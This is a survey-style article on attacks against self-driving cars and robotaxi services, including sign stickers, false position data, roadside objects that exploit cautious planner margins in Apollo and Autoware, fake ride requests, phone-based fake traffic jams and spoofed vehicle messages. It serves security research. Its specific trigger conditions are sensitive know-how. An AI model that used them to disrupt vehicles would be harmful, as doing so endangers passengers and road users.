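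Stickers on road signs show why a single score would mislead. Anyone can put up a sticker, and earlier studies reported that specially designed patterns could hide a sign from image-recognition software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on four commercial car models from best-selling US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, model used to design the pattern, and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car.

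Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the gap. Once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign until it has driven past, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work every time the car might detect it. If the car checks ten independent images, a sticker that hides the sign in each image 90% of the time hides it in all ten only 35% of the time. A fake sign that is detected in each image just 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being stored. Real camera images are not independent, but memory still makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time when Wang and colleagues accounted for memory.

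### Scoring the attacker's effort

Vehicle engineers have a more formal way to estimate how hard an attack is. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard carmakers use in threat analyses for vehicle approval, includes an example method that gives an attack points for five factors, with more points meaning a harder attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the point values.

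| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity to reach the system | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

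A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An attack that uses an object at the roadside might score only 1, for an easy opportunity. Someone who wants to alter messages inside a car might need six months (17), expert skills (6) and a difficult opportunity (10), for a total of 33. If somebody else publishes a method, an imitator might need only a week (1) and proficient skills (3), with the same difficult opportunity (10), which lowers the total to 14 and raises the rating from very low to medium.

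Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on car hardware. In one example, an electromagnetic pulse disrupts a computer's check on its own software. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop it, even with unlimited access to the hardware. Once it can be copied, it scores 11 (high) for someone using their own car or a spare part, 15 (medium) for a mechanic with the car in the workshop, and 21 (low) for a stranger who must get to the car unnoticed. A feasibility rating therefore applies only to a particular kind of attacker at a particular time.

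The standard's two simpler methods have the opposite problem, as they rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low. An attack through an open debugging port gets the same rating as extracting a key from a hardened chip. These methods also classify attackers by how they reach a computer, so they are a poor fit for a bystander who leaves an object at the kerb and never touches the car.

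None of the five factors measures the chance of getting caught. The scores can also hide untested assumptions about the defence. Breier and Hou point out that a very low rating for a hardware attack implies that the product resists it strongly, whether or not anyone has checked. When the stakes are high enough, they would not count the product's resistance until the manufacturer has evidence of it.

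### Routes proposed in *Adversarial Planning*

Vie and colleagues devote a short section of their paper to how an attacker could change a planning instance in practice. They present it as the highlights of an ongoing survey.

| Proposed route | Access level | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| False messages between vehicles | Radio proximity | Argument, with a reference to earlier research |
| False traffic data | Ordinary customer | Artist's stunt with 99 phones, on a service in use |
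| Darkness, shadows or reflections that confuse a robot's vision | Bystander | Known weakness, but no deliberate attack |
| Altered stock and equipment records in a chemical plant | Network intruder | Argument |
| Heavy computing or network load from a machine in a data centre | Ordinary customer | Argument |

Vie and colleagues say the section presents scenarios in which planning instances "can be (and have been) targeted by adversaries". Only the phone stunt supports "have been", and they introduce it as an anecdote. The other routes are plausible, but the section describes no incident or experiment for any of them, so it is best read as a list of places to look for vulnerabilities.

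These attack routes also differ from the deletions that Vie and colleagues tested. Fake congestion makes a street look slower and extra load makes a server look busier, but the planner can still choose that street or server, so the disruption rates from the experiments do not apply to these attacks.

### What attack researchers assume

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers, nearly all from 2017 to 2021, on attacks and defences for the AI components of self-driving cars. Two-thirds of the attacks were "white-box", meaning that the attacker had complete knowledge of the system. Another 24.1% assumed partial knowledge, and only 9.3% were "black-box", with no access to the car's internals. None of the papers studied prediction or planning.

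Most evaluations also tested only the component under attack. Only 25.4% measured how the whole vehicle behaved, and for camera-based object detection the share was 7.4%. The equivalent figure in an earlier review of drone security was 100%. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the price of a self-driving test car, about $250,000. Testing the whole vehicle matters because later stages of the software can compensate for an error. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack could fool object detection up to 98% of the time and still not affect the software that tracks objects from one image to the next.

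*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers only attacks that made a whole vehicle fail. The review selected 21 papers from 9,748 search results, 18 on cars and three on drones. Most of the tests were in simulation. Only four of the papers treated the AI model as a black box, but almost none required inside knowledge of the rest of the vehicle.

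Many attacks look more accessible than they are. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed 21 papers and grouped 12 as describing attacks from outside the car, for instance with a poster or a laser. A bystander could put up the poster, but designing it usually requires the model's internal details. The reviewers consider such attacks less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. They also had to infer the threat model of many papers from the description of the algorithm, because the papers did not state it.

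The only planning attack among the 21 needs much more privileged access, because the attacker has to corrupt the training of a system that controls cars in congested traffic. Later, a certain combination of speeds and positions makes the victim's car accelerate or brake wrongly and hit the car in front.

Neither review is a fair measure of how vulnerable planners are. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues included only attacks on deep-learning components, which leaves out attacks on the hand-written planning rules that Wan and colleagues studied. They also excluded papers that ran an attack on a vehicle but reported no failure of the vehicle as a whole, so their sample cannot show how often attacks cause no such failure.

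### An attack from inside the car

*Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner of the kind the taxonomy left out. OpenPlanner 2.5, used by a driverless shuttle programme in Europe, generates several parallel paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost depends on the risk of collision ahead and to the side, distance from the central path, changes between paths, and visibility. All of this relies on data on the car's position.

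Roberts and colleagues gave the planner false position values, or delivered the correct ones late, while the car overtook a slower vehicle. They ran the manoeuvre 300 times without an attack and 100 times for each change.

| Change | Overtaking completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% |
| Position wrong by 20–25 cm sideways | 24% | 24% |
| Position wrong by about 1 m sideways | 0% | 13% |
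| Position 0.3 seconds late | 51% | 20% |
| Position 1 second late | 29% | 41% |

The car crashed less often with the one-metre error than with the smaller error because it mostly braked and got stuck in the passing lane. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the completion rate barely changed but collisions rose from 4.6% to 20%, although Roberts and colleagues describe the effect of short delays as minimal. The true increase may be smaller, since the outcomes listed for the normal runs add up to only about 90%.

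This evidence comes from a simple simulator that left out the sensors and object detection. The planner was still in development and failed almost half the time without any attack. Roberts and colleagues also report seeing similar behaviour in a real shuttle, where someone had to brake manually, but they do not attribute it to an attacker.

The attack also assumes a lot of access, since the attacker is already on the car's internal network through a compromised software library, an insider or a flaw in the messaging system. Roberts and colleagues mention that an outsider might falsify the position with fake satellite signals, depending on the car's sensors, but they did not test this. A 20 cm error could therefore come from a network intruder or from someone nearby with a transmitter, and the experiment shows only what happens after the error reaches the planner.

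Someone with internal access could also do something cruder, such as changing which lane the car believes it is in. Breier and Hou offer a useful test for comparing attacks, in which one "dominates" another if it can do at least as much damage and needs no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. For an attacker who just wants a crash, the cruder change may well dominate. Roberts and colleagues argue that engineers would probably notice it, whereas they could mistake a small position error for sensor noise. That is a good reason to study small errors, but Roberts and colleagues did not test whether a monitoring system would miss them.

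Engineers disagree about how much a car's outer defences protect it. Ma argues in *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* that standard threat analysis concentrates on external connections and overlooks the messages between programs inside the vehicle. Those programs often assume that any message they receive is legitimate, so an intruder who reaches one of them may be able to feed false data directly to the planner. Ma has first-hand knowledge of such software as a cybersecurity engineer at the driverless-truck company PlusAI, but the article's main example is hypothetical, and Ma describes the first serious cyberattack on a deployed self-driving system as still to come.

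## Objects and road users that make a self-driving car stop

A bystander can change only what is around a car, not the messages inside it. That may be enough to stop the car if its behavioural planning treats harmless things as reasons to stop. Wan and colleagues expected such flaws to be common, because a driverless-car company has more to lose from one fatal crash than from many needless stops. A crash can bring lawsuits, suspend a service or force the sale of the business, so developers have reason to choose cautious settings. Wan and colleagues also cite a report that Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because human drivers took advantage of their caution.

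A weakness called "semantic denial of service" makes a self-driving car stop for no good reason or give up a turn or lane change that it needs to reach its destination.

### An open lane that the planner treats as blocked

Wan and colleagues found one of these flaws in version 5.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. When the car follows a lane, the planner calculates the lane's free width. It adds a 0.4 m safety margin around each nearby stationary object. Where a margin reaches into the lane, the planner subtracts that strip from the free width. If the remaining width is less than the width of the car, which Apollo sets at 2.11 m, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

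Suppose the lane is 2.7 m wide, the minimum for urban areas, and a cardboard box stands 0.1 m outside each edge. The first 0.1 m of each margin lies outside the lane and the other 0.3 m lies inside it. The planner therefore calculates a free width of:

2.7 − 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.10 m

This is one centimetre too narrow, so the planner stops the car in front of an empty lane. The boxes are actually 2.9 m apart, and a car driving down the middle would clear each of them by 39.5 cm. On a single-lane road, the car has no other way forward and stays there until somebody intervenes.

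If each box stood one centimetre further out, the free width would be 2.12 m and the car would drive on. Apollo needs 2.91 m between the objects (the car plus two margins), so objects outside the lane can cause this stop only if the lane is narrower than that. Autoware, another open-source driving system, has a similar flaw with a margin of 1.2 m. Wan and colleagues calculate that this flaw affects single-lane roads up to 4.35 m wide, which includes many ordinary ones.

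### Testing for too much caution

A test program can easily recognise a collision. A needless stop is harder to recognise, because stopping is often the right decision. Wan and colleagues dealt with this by writing "planning invariants", which are rules about when a planner should carry on. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, limits on the objects nearby, and the behaviour to expect if every object respects those limits. For lane following, it amounts to:

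every nearby object respects its limits → the car does not stop

The limits depend on the type of object. A stationary object must be completely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A pedestrian must stay off the road and show no intention of entering it. A vehicle must stay in another lane, or follow the car at a safe distance and no faster than the car is moving. Wan and colleagues based these limits on common driving norms, including California's driver handbook, and wrote invariants for eight situations such as lane changes, junctions and parking.

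The testing program PlanFuzz looks for arrangements of objects that respect the limits but still make the planner stop or give up. It uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many arrangements, keeps the most promising, and combines and alters them to produce the next batch. If an alteration pushes a box into the road, PlanFuzz moves the box to the nearest permitted position.

PlanFuzz uses calculations inside the planner's code to identify promising arrangements, because the planner's final decision stays at "go" until it suddenly changes to "stop". In the lane example, moving the boxes closer might reduce the calculated width from 2.40 m to 2.20 m. The car would still keep driving, but the margin before it stops would shrink from 29 cm to 9 cm, so PlanFuzz would try moving the boxes even closer. It also measures how many steps of the program's logic separate the current run from a decision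 to stop.

Wan and colleagues tested how much these features helped by running each version of the program ten times, for up to 24 hours per run. The full program took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. The average rose to 208 seconds when random search replaced guidance from the code, and to 165 seconds without the step that keeps objects within their limits. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws. All these runs started from traffic scenes in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so the 46 seconds excludes the time needed to find a suitable scene. The full search used scenes from 40 simulated drives. The paper gives the number of scenes as 28,789 in its evaluation but 11,912 in its introduction.

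### Nine flaws in Apollo and Autoware

Wan and colleagues tested the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They found two flaws in Autoware and seven in Apollo. All seven were present in both Apollo versions, although the two planners differ substantially.

| Situation | Software | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
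| Changing lane | Apollo | Vehicle following the car | Lane change abandoned |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a blockage | Apollo | Vehicle or object beyond the blockage | Permanent stop |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass a blockage | Apollo | Object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
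| Junction with a stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycle off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Wan and colleagues checked every case by hand and reported no false alarms. That result depends on accepting their invariants, which are judgements about good driving. Some people might defend a brief stop for a pedestrian standing near a crossing, since the pedestrian could still step out, but waiting there forever is much harder to defend.

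The researchers then reproduced three of the flaws with the complete driving software in a simulator, running each scenario more than ten times. In the Autoware case, the car stopped about 10 m before two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane. The car was still stopped half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move.

The second case involved Apollo's rule for junctions with stop signs on every approach, where vehicles leave in the order they arrive. The planner lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before the car and waits for them to go. It counts anything within 5 m of the centre of a lane as waiting in that lane, although even a typical highway lane extends only 1.8 m from its centre. The planner therefore listed bicycles parked beside the road, and the simulated car waited indefinitely for them at an otherwise empty junction.

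In the third case, a car driving behind the victim prevented it from changing lane. Apollo treats a vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 m of that lane's centre. Where lanes are 3.55 m wide, a 2.11 m wide car in the middle of the victim's own lane has its near side 2.495 m from the centre of the next lane, so the planner counts it as an obstruction even though it is entirely outside the target lane. A driver could keep following the victim and block each new route, but this takes much more effort than leaving a box at the roadside, and the victim's cameras would have a clear view of the car.

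Wan and colleagues also tested the Autoware flaw with a real vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner. They marked out a 3.5 m lane in a car park and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the car while it recorded sensor data. When the researchers ran Autoware on the recordings, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, although the software never controlled the car.

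### Why the flaws are hard to fix

Only one of the nine flaws, involving an off-road object near a blockage, looks like an ordinary programming mistake that a patch could correct. The other eight come from cautious settings or cautious guesses about what other road users will do. A smaller margin would open the lane in the example but would also leave less room for error when the car passes a real hazard.

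Wan and colleagues suggest varying the margin with the circumstances, since a slower car needs less room. If Apollo reduced its margin to 0.3 m at very low speed, the calculated width in the example would rise to 2.30 m and the car could creep past the boxes. Developers would also have to account for the size of the vehicle and the state of the road. Wan and colleagues also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. They leave both ideas to future work.

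A developer who changes a margin also has to check the result across many situations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight autopilots could pass a difficult test and still fail an easier one. For example, a car might drive between two boxes in a narrow lane but stop in a wider one.

Tests of this kind can also check whether a car is too cautious or not cautious enough. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) estimates how far away other vehicles must be for a waiting car to go safely, and compares this with the behaviour of Apollo, Autoware and two other autopilots. To get the same result each time, the researchers had to change how Autoware schedules its internal tasks and stop Apollo from running several tasks at once, so in normal operation the same scene may not always lead to the same decision.

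### Who could find and use such a flaw

PlanFuzz is intended for developers, who already have the planner source code it needs. A bystander could trigger a flaw without the code, even by accident. Finding a flaw on purpose is harder if the company keeps its software secret, because an outsider has to learn from watching the cars. If the software is open source, anyone with the skill can run the same search as the developers.

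The study covers old software. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, then the latest version. Baidu has since released newer versions, and the Autoware project has replaced Autoware.AI with a new code base, so the margins and thresholds may have changed. Wan and colleagues also did not test the software of any commercial robotaxi fleet. Their results are therefore better evidence that cautious rules produce this kind of flaw than that any particular robotaxi has it in 2026.

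### Protests and blocked cars

Bystanders can also stop commercial robotaxis by cruder means. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, describes a campaign by the activist group Safe Street Rebel, which showed in a video that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a car. The group told people to choose empty cars. It was protesting ahead of a 13 July 2023 vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, could expand their services in San Francisco.

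The activists complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The city's fire chief had similar concerns and said her department had logged 66 incidents involving the cars since May 2022. Cruise said the cones had little effect on its fleet. Taylor gives no count of disabled cars, so the campaign shows that the method worked, but how much disruption it caused is unclear.

Stopping is a sensible response to a cone on the car's own bonnet, so it does not expose the kind of flaw that PlanFuzz is designed to find. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but an empty robotaxi has to wait for somebody else to do it, even with a better planner. Remote staff can free some stuck cars, but they cannot lift a cone.

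People can also block a car with their bodies. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a car while its passenger told them to move. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, reports that a crowd in San Francisco surrounded Waymo cars at about 2 a.m. and some men climbed on one. Three cars were stalled at one point, and police had to clear the crowd.

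Waymo can do little to make its cars more assertive in these situations. According to Hoodline (2026), which cites a newspaper report, the company told a passenger that it would not remotely order a car to leave while someone was standing nearby. The passenger could not take over the driving either. This protects people outside the car, including the attacker, but makes those inside less safe. However, one passenger quoted in SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and urged him to hand over his wallet or phone. He was also reassured that the car's cameras were recording.

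### Cars that did not stop when they should have

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake, failing to stop for road closures. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026. Its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. In six, all in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

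According to the filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second is a planning error, in which the software ranks entering a closed lane as the lesser danger. The filing does not give the number of events due to each cause.

Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

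Two other recalls followed the same pattern. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that some cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then kept going. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator about five more incidents that month after the company said it had made updates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) says that cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

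These recalls concern accidental failures, and none of the filings or reports describes an attacker. But they show why a developer cannot protect a car from pranks just by making it less cautious. Waymo's cars have stopped for a cone on the bonnet and driven between cones on a freeway, so the company has to correct both too much caution and too little.

### False predictions about other cars

A planner also depends on predictions of what other road users will do next. A prediction model uses a vehicle's recent positions and speeds, often with an image of the map, to calculate where the vehicle is likely to be over the next few seconds. The planner then keeps the car away from those positions. If the model wrongly predicts that another vehicle will be in the way, the planner may brake even though the road ahead is clear.

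Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, tested how sensitive two prediction models, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, are to changes in their inputs. They altered one input at a time and measured the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. Nearly all the sensitivity came from the most recent position and speed, partly because both models start the whole prediction from the latest reading. The changes were also very large, at half the normal range of each input, or 40 m for position and 15 m/s for speed.

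Changing the map image by only 0.01, on a scale with a range of 1, increased the typical error by about 17% in both models. In one example, a change of 0.025, which a person would not notice, raised Trajectron++'s error from 1.34 m to 4.79 m.

Gibson and colleagues tested whether false predictions could stop a car by connecting Trajectron++ to a simple planner in one recorded scene, in which a self-driving car follows a human driver. The planner moves the car as close as possible to its goal while keeping it on the road and at least 15 m from the other car's predicted position. When they altered the map image, the prediction error rose from 1.97 m to 26.52 m, and the planner brought the car to an abrupt halt from 17.6 m/s (63 km/h). Setting the other car's latest speed to zero had the same effect.

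The test with the altered map is weak evidence for a stealthy attack. The change that stopped the car had a size of 20, which is 800 times larger than the unnoticeable one and 20 times the normal range of the image, so a basic input check could reject it. To work out the most damaging change, the method also used the other car's real future path, which an attacker on the road would not know. The planner had no limit on braking, so it could stop the car in one time step, whereas a real car braking hard would need about two seconds.

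The false speed reading is more plausible, because a careful planner should brake if the car ahead appears to have stopped. Gibson and colleagues suggest that an attacker might send false data through the sensors or radio messages between vehicles, but they fed the false data directly to the model.

### Tests on learned and end-to-end drivers

Many newer systems replace some or all hand-written rules with a trained model. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out that an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, gives an attacker a single target that spans perception, planning and control. An attack on the camera image may change the steering or braking without passing through a separate planner that could reject a strange result.

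The test closest to PlanFuzz's threat model is in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), which put two end-to-end research models, UniAD and VAD, in simulated traffic. In ordinary traffic, both scored above 0.8 out of 1 for overall driving and for completion, but they did markedly worse when nearby vehicles drove in ways designed to cause trouble. This did not require tampering with the victim's software or sensors. But the nearby vehicles created real danger, so a poor result does not mean that something harmless stopped the car.

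Interpreting such results also requires knowing how well the models drive without an attack. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a different simulated test with no attacker, UniAD had the highest success rate of five models, at only 47%. An attack can cause far fewer additional failures when a model already fails more than half its tests, and results for research models this unreliable may not apply to commercial fleets.

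Most of the other recent tests alter what the camera sees. *UniAda* (2026) created a single, barely visible pattern that works on many images and affects both steering and acceleration. On three driving models, it caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those of the closest competing attack. These figures do not show how often a car would stop or crash. An attacker would normally need access inside the car to add the pattern to the camera's digital images. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) names printed patches on roadside structures and interference through vehicle radio networks as other possible routes.

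*AD$^2$* (2026) assumes an attacker who does not know how the model works. It tests the effects of sound that blurs the camera image, electromagnetic interference that distorts it, and false objects added to it digitally. Someone near the car with the right equipment might be able to carry out the first two attacks, but the third again requires access to the image data. In the tests, each driving decision affected the model's next camera image, so a small steering error could put the car in a worse position for its next decision. The paper also proposes a fast detector for such attacks.

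In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on real hardware, but the cars were small models that drove at 1 to 2 m/s with one camera and no special defences. For most of the attacks, they assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car. The exception was projecting false lane lines onto the ground, which a bystander could do. The false lines caused large steering errors without slowing the computer, so a monitor that checked only processing speed would have missed the attack. Attacks that delayed or dropped images slowed the system but barely changed the steering. Nguyen and colleagues propose using these differences to identify an attack while it is happening.

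None of these tests checks systematically whether a harmless roadside object can make a learned driving model stop. PlanFuzz did this for hand-written rules, and Wan and colleagues think their method could be adapted. A trained model has no line of code that compares 2.10 m with 2.11 m, but a tester could measure how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and use that to guide the search. The invariants could stay the same, because they describe the road and the expected behaviour, not the software. Repairs would be harder, since there is no single margin to change. The developer might have to retrain the model and retest it in situations it used to handle well.

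## False ride requests, traffic reports and positions

Someone who sends false information about demand, traffic or position can redirect cars several streets away, because dispatch and route planners depend on reports from phones, vehicles and satellites. Operators can check only part of each report. For example, a robotaxi company can confirm that a ride request came from a registered account with a working payment card, but not that the customer intends to get in.

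Other software usually combines these reports into an estimate, and the planner works as if the estimate were correct. Suppose cars normally take two minutes to drive along a 1 km street at 30 km/h. If the phones on that street report 5 km/h, the estimated travel time rises to 12 minutes, and a route planner sends cars along a four-minute detour. If the street is actually clear, each diverted car loses two minutes.

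| Report | Estimate | Possible change in the plan | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride request | Demand at a pick-up point | Too many cars go to one street | Ordinary customer |
| Phone's speed and location | Travel time on a road | Routes avoid a clear road | Ordinary customer |
| Radio message from a car | Queues and arrival times at a junction | A light stays green for an empty lane | Radio proximity |
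| Satellite signal | Vehicle's own position | The car plans from the wrong place | Radio proximity |

### Fifty ride requests on one street

In July 2025, about 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk and all ordered a Waymo driverless taxi at the same time. Riley Walz, a software engineer, organised the prank and made it public that October. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes his account. Nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. Waymo eventually stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning. Walz called the prank a "DDOS", or distributed denial of service, in which many sources together overload a system.

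Almost everything known about the prank comes from Walz. Hoodline places it near Coit Tower, while SFist (2025) suggested the street might be near the Presidio. The number of requests is clearer than the number of cars that arrived. Bedigan reports that 50 arrived, and Hoodline reports "dozens". Alphabet did not comment at the time, and Waymo did not respond when Hong asked about it a year later for *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026).

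Even so, the prank is good evidence that ordinary customers can disrupt a commercial dispatch system. If all 50 people paid the fee, the prank cost them $250 in total. Finding 50 volunteers was harder. An attacker with enough fake or stolen accounts would not need volunteers, but would have to get past the company's account and payment checks.

The pranksters did not break into any system, although Hong presents the prank as a cybersecurity problem and notes that California requires robotaxi companies to follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. Stricter identity checks would not have helped, because the requests came from real people at the locations they gave. Limiting how many cars the dispatcher sends to one street would address the problem more directly. The dispatcher could use the street's length and whether it has a second exit, both shown on a map, to estimate how many cars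 fit.

Such a limit would also help with genuine crowds. Walz compared the effect of his prank to the end of a big concert. A year later, a real crowd caused worse trouble. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow.

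A higher no-show fee would discourage pranksters, but it would also penalise customers who cannot find their car. The cars in Walz's prank were gone within minutes, but because service was suspended, people living nearby could not order a ride for the rest of the night. Someone who wanted to cut off a neighbourhood could try to trigger such a suspension.

### The attack on Yandex Taxi

On 1 September 2022, many false orders on Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, sent drivers to one address in the Fili area of western Moscow. Their cars blocked the surrounding roads.

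Accounts differ on how many taxis were involved in the attack. Holroyd, in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow*, describes hundreds of drivers but only dozens of fake orders. Yandex's press service, which DIGIT quotes, put the number of drivers at "several dozen". Holderith (2022), in *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address*, repeats an allegation that the hackers ordered every cab in the area. An order normally summons one taxi, so dozens of orders fit better with dozens of drivers than with hundreds. Holroyd also says the videos show dozens of taxis.

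Reports of how long the disruption lasted range from 40 minutes to more than two hours. Yandex told DIGIT that the attack lasted less than an hour, while Holroyd cites Forbes as reporting that the traffic jam lasted over two hours. Both may be right, since taxis could have remained stuck after the false orders stopped.

It is also unclear how much access the attackers had. Yandex described an attempt to disrupt the service with bulk orders, which an attacker might place through ordinary customer accounts. Holderith describes a breach in which hackers briefly took control of the service, which would mean they had broken into the network. According to Holroyd, the hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility, but Holderith writes that nobody had identified the attackers.

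This was a deliberate attack on a working service during the war in Ukraine, unlike the Waymo prank. It also shows that human drivers don't prevent this kind of disruption, because they go where the app sends them. But a driver can decide to cancel and leave, whereas an empty robotaxi waits until its software or a staff member changes the plan.

Yandex promised to compensate drivers and said it had improved its algorithm for detecting such attacks, but it did not explain how in its published statements. A useful check would compare orders with one another, because dozens of requests for the same address within a few minutes are suspicious even if each looks normal. The dispatcher could then hold back most of the cars until the first few customers had boarded. This would slow pick-ups after a concert, but it would not cut off the area completely.

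### Traffic jams that do not exist

Navigation services estimate traffic partly from the phones of people on the road. In 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert created a false traffic jam on Google Maps by pulling 99 second-hand smartphones along a street in a handcart. The Japan Media Arts Festival's award page for the work, *Google Maps Hacks*, says the street turned from green to red on the map and the service directed cars to other routes.

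Android Authority describes how the trick worked, citing Weckert's interview with a German newspaper. Each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation in Google Maps. The cart had to keep moving, because Maps showed no jam when it stood still. The jam also disappeared if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed.

That last detail makes sense, because one car moving freely is good evidence that the road is open. It also limits the trick to nearly empty streets, where a false jam delays few people. But drivers who follow the map will avoid a street marked red, so fewer cars will pass through to correct the estimate, and the false jam may last longer than the street's usual traffic would suggest.

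Researchers had already produced the same effect without a cart. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes a Sybil attack on the navigation app Waze, in which one attacker poses as many users. In the attack, software posing as drivers built up good reputations and sent false positions, which created false traffic jams on the map and changed the routes that Waze offered. Waze had more than 50 million users at the time, and Google Maps used its traffic information.

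*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) calls such software drivers "ghost riders". It found that a large group of them could outnumber honest users, and that they could follow individual Waze users through the day unseen. The paper proposes a defence in which two phones exchange a signed record when they are physically close together. Real phones gradually build up links with many others, while phones that exist only in software do not.

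This would make large software attacks much harder, but Weckert's phones were real and on the street. To catch them, a service would have to notice that 99 phones were moving at walking pace within a space smaller than a car. That check could mistake a full bus in heavy traffic for the same trick, because the bus also carries dozens of phones close together at low speed. Independent measurements, such as vehicle counts from road sensors, would be more reliable where they exist.

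It is unclear whether Weckert's handcart trick would still work in 2026. Google replied publicly with a joke about loving creative uses of Maps, and had not contacted Weckert by the time of his later interview with Android Authority. Neither article reports a specific fix. A robotaxi company can rely less on such data by giving more weight to speeds that its own cars measure, since an outsider with a phone cannot falsify those.

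### One false car at a traffic light

Some traffic lights plan their timing from radio messages in which cars broadcast their position, speed and direction. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) tested whether one car sending false messages could cause a traffic jam. They targeted I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. In earlier tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6%.

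I-SIG estimates when each car will reach the stop line, then searches for the order and length of green lights that minimises everyone's total delay. It has to finish within the minimum length of a green light, usually five to seven seconds, and the roadside computer is slow, so the developers limited it to planning two stages ahead. Each stream of traffic therefore gets only one green light in the plan, which may leave some cars unserved. I-SIG first looks for the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay.

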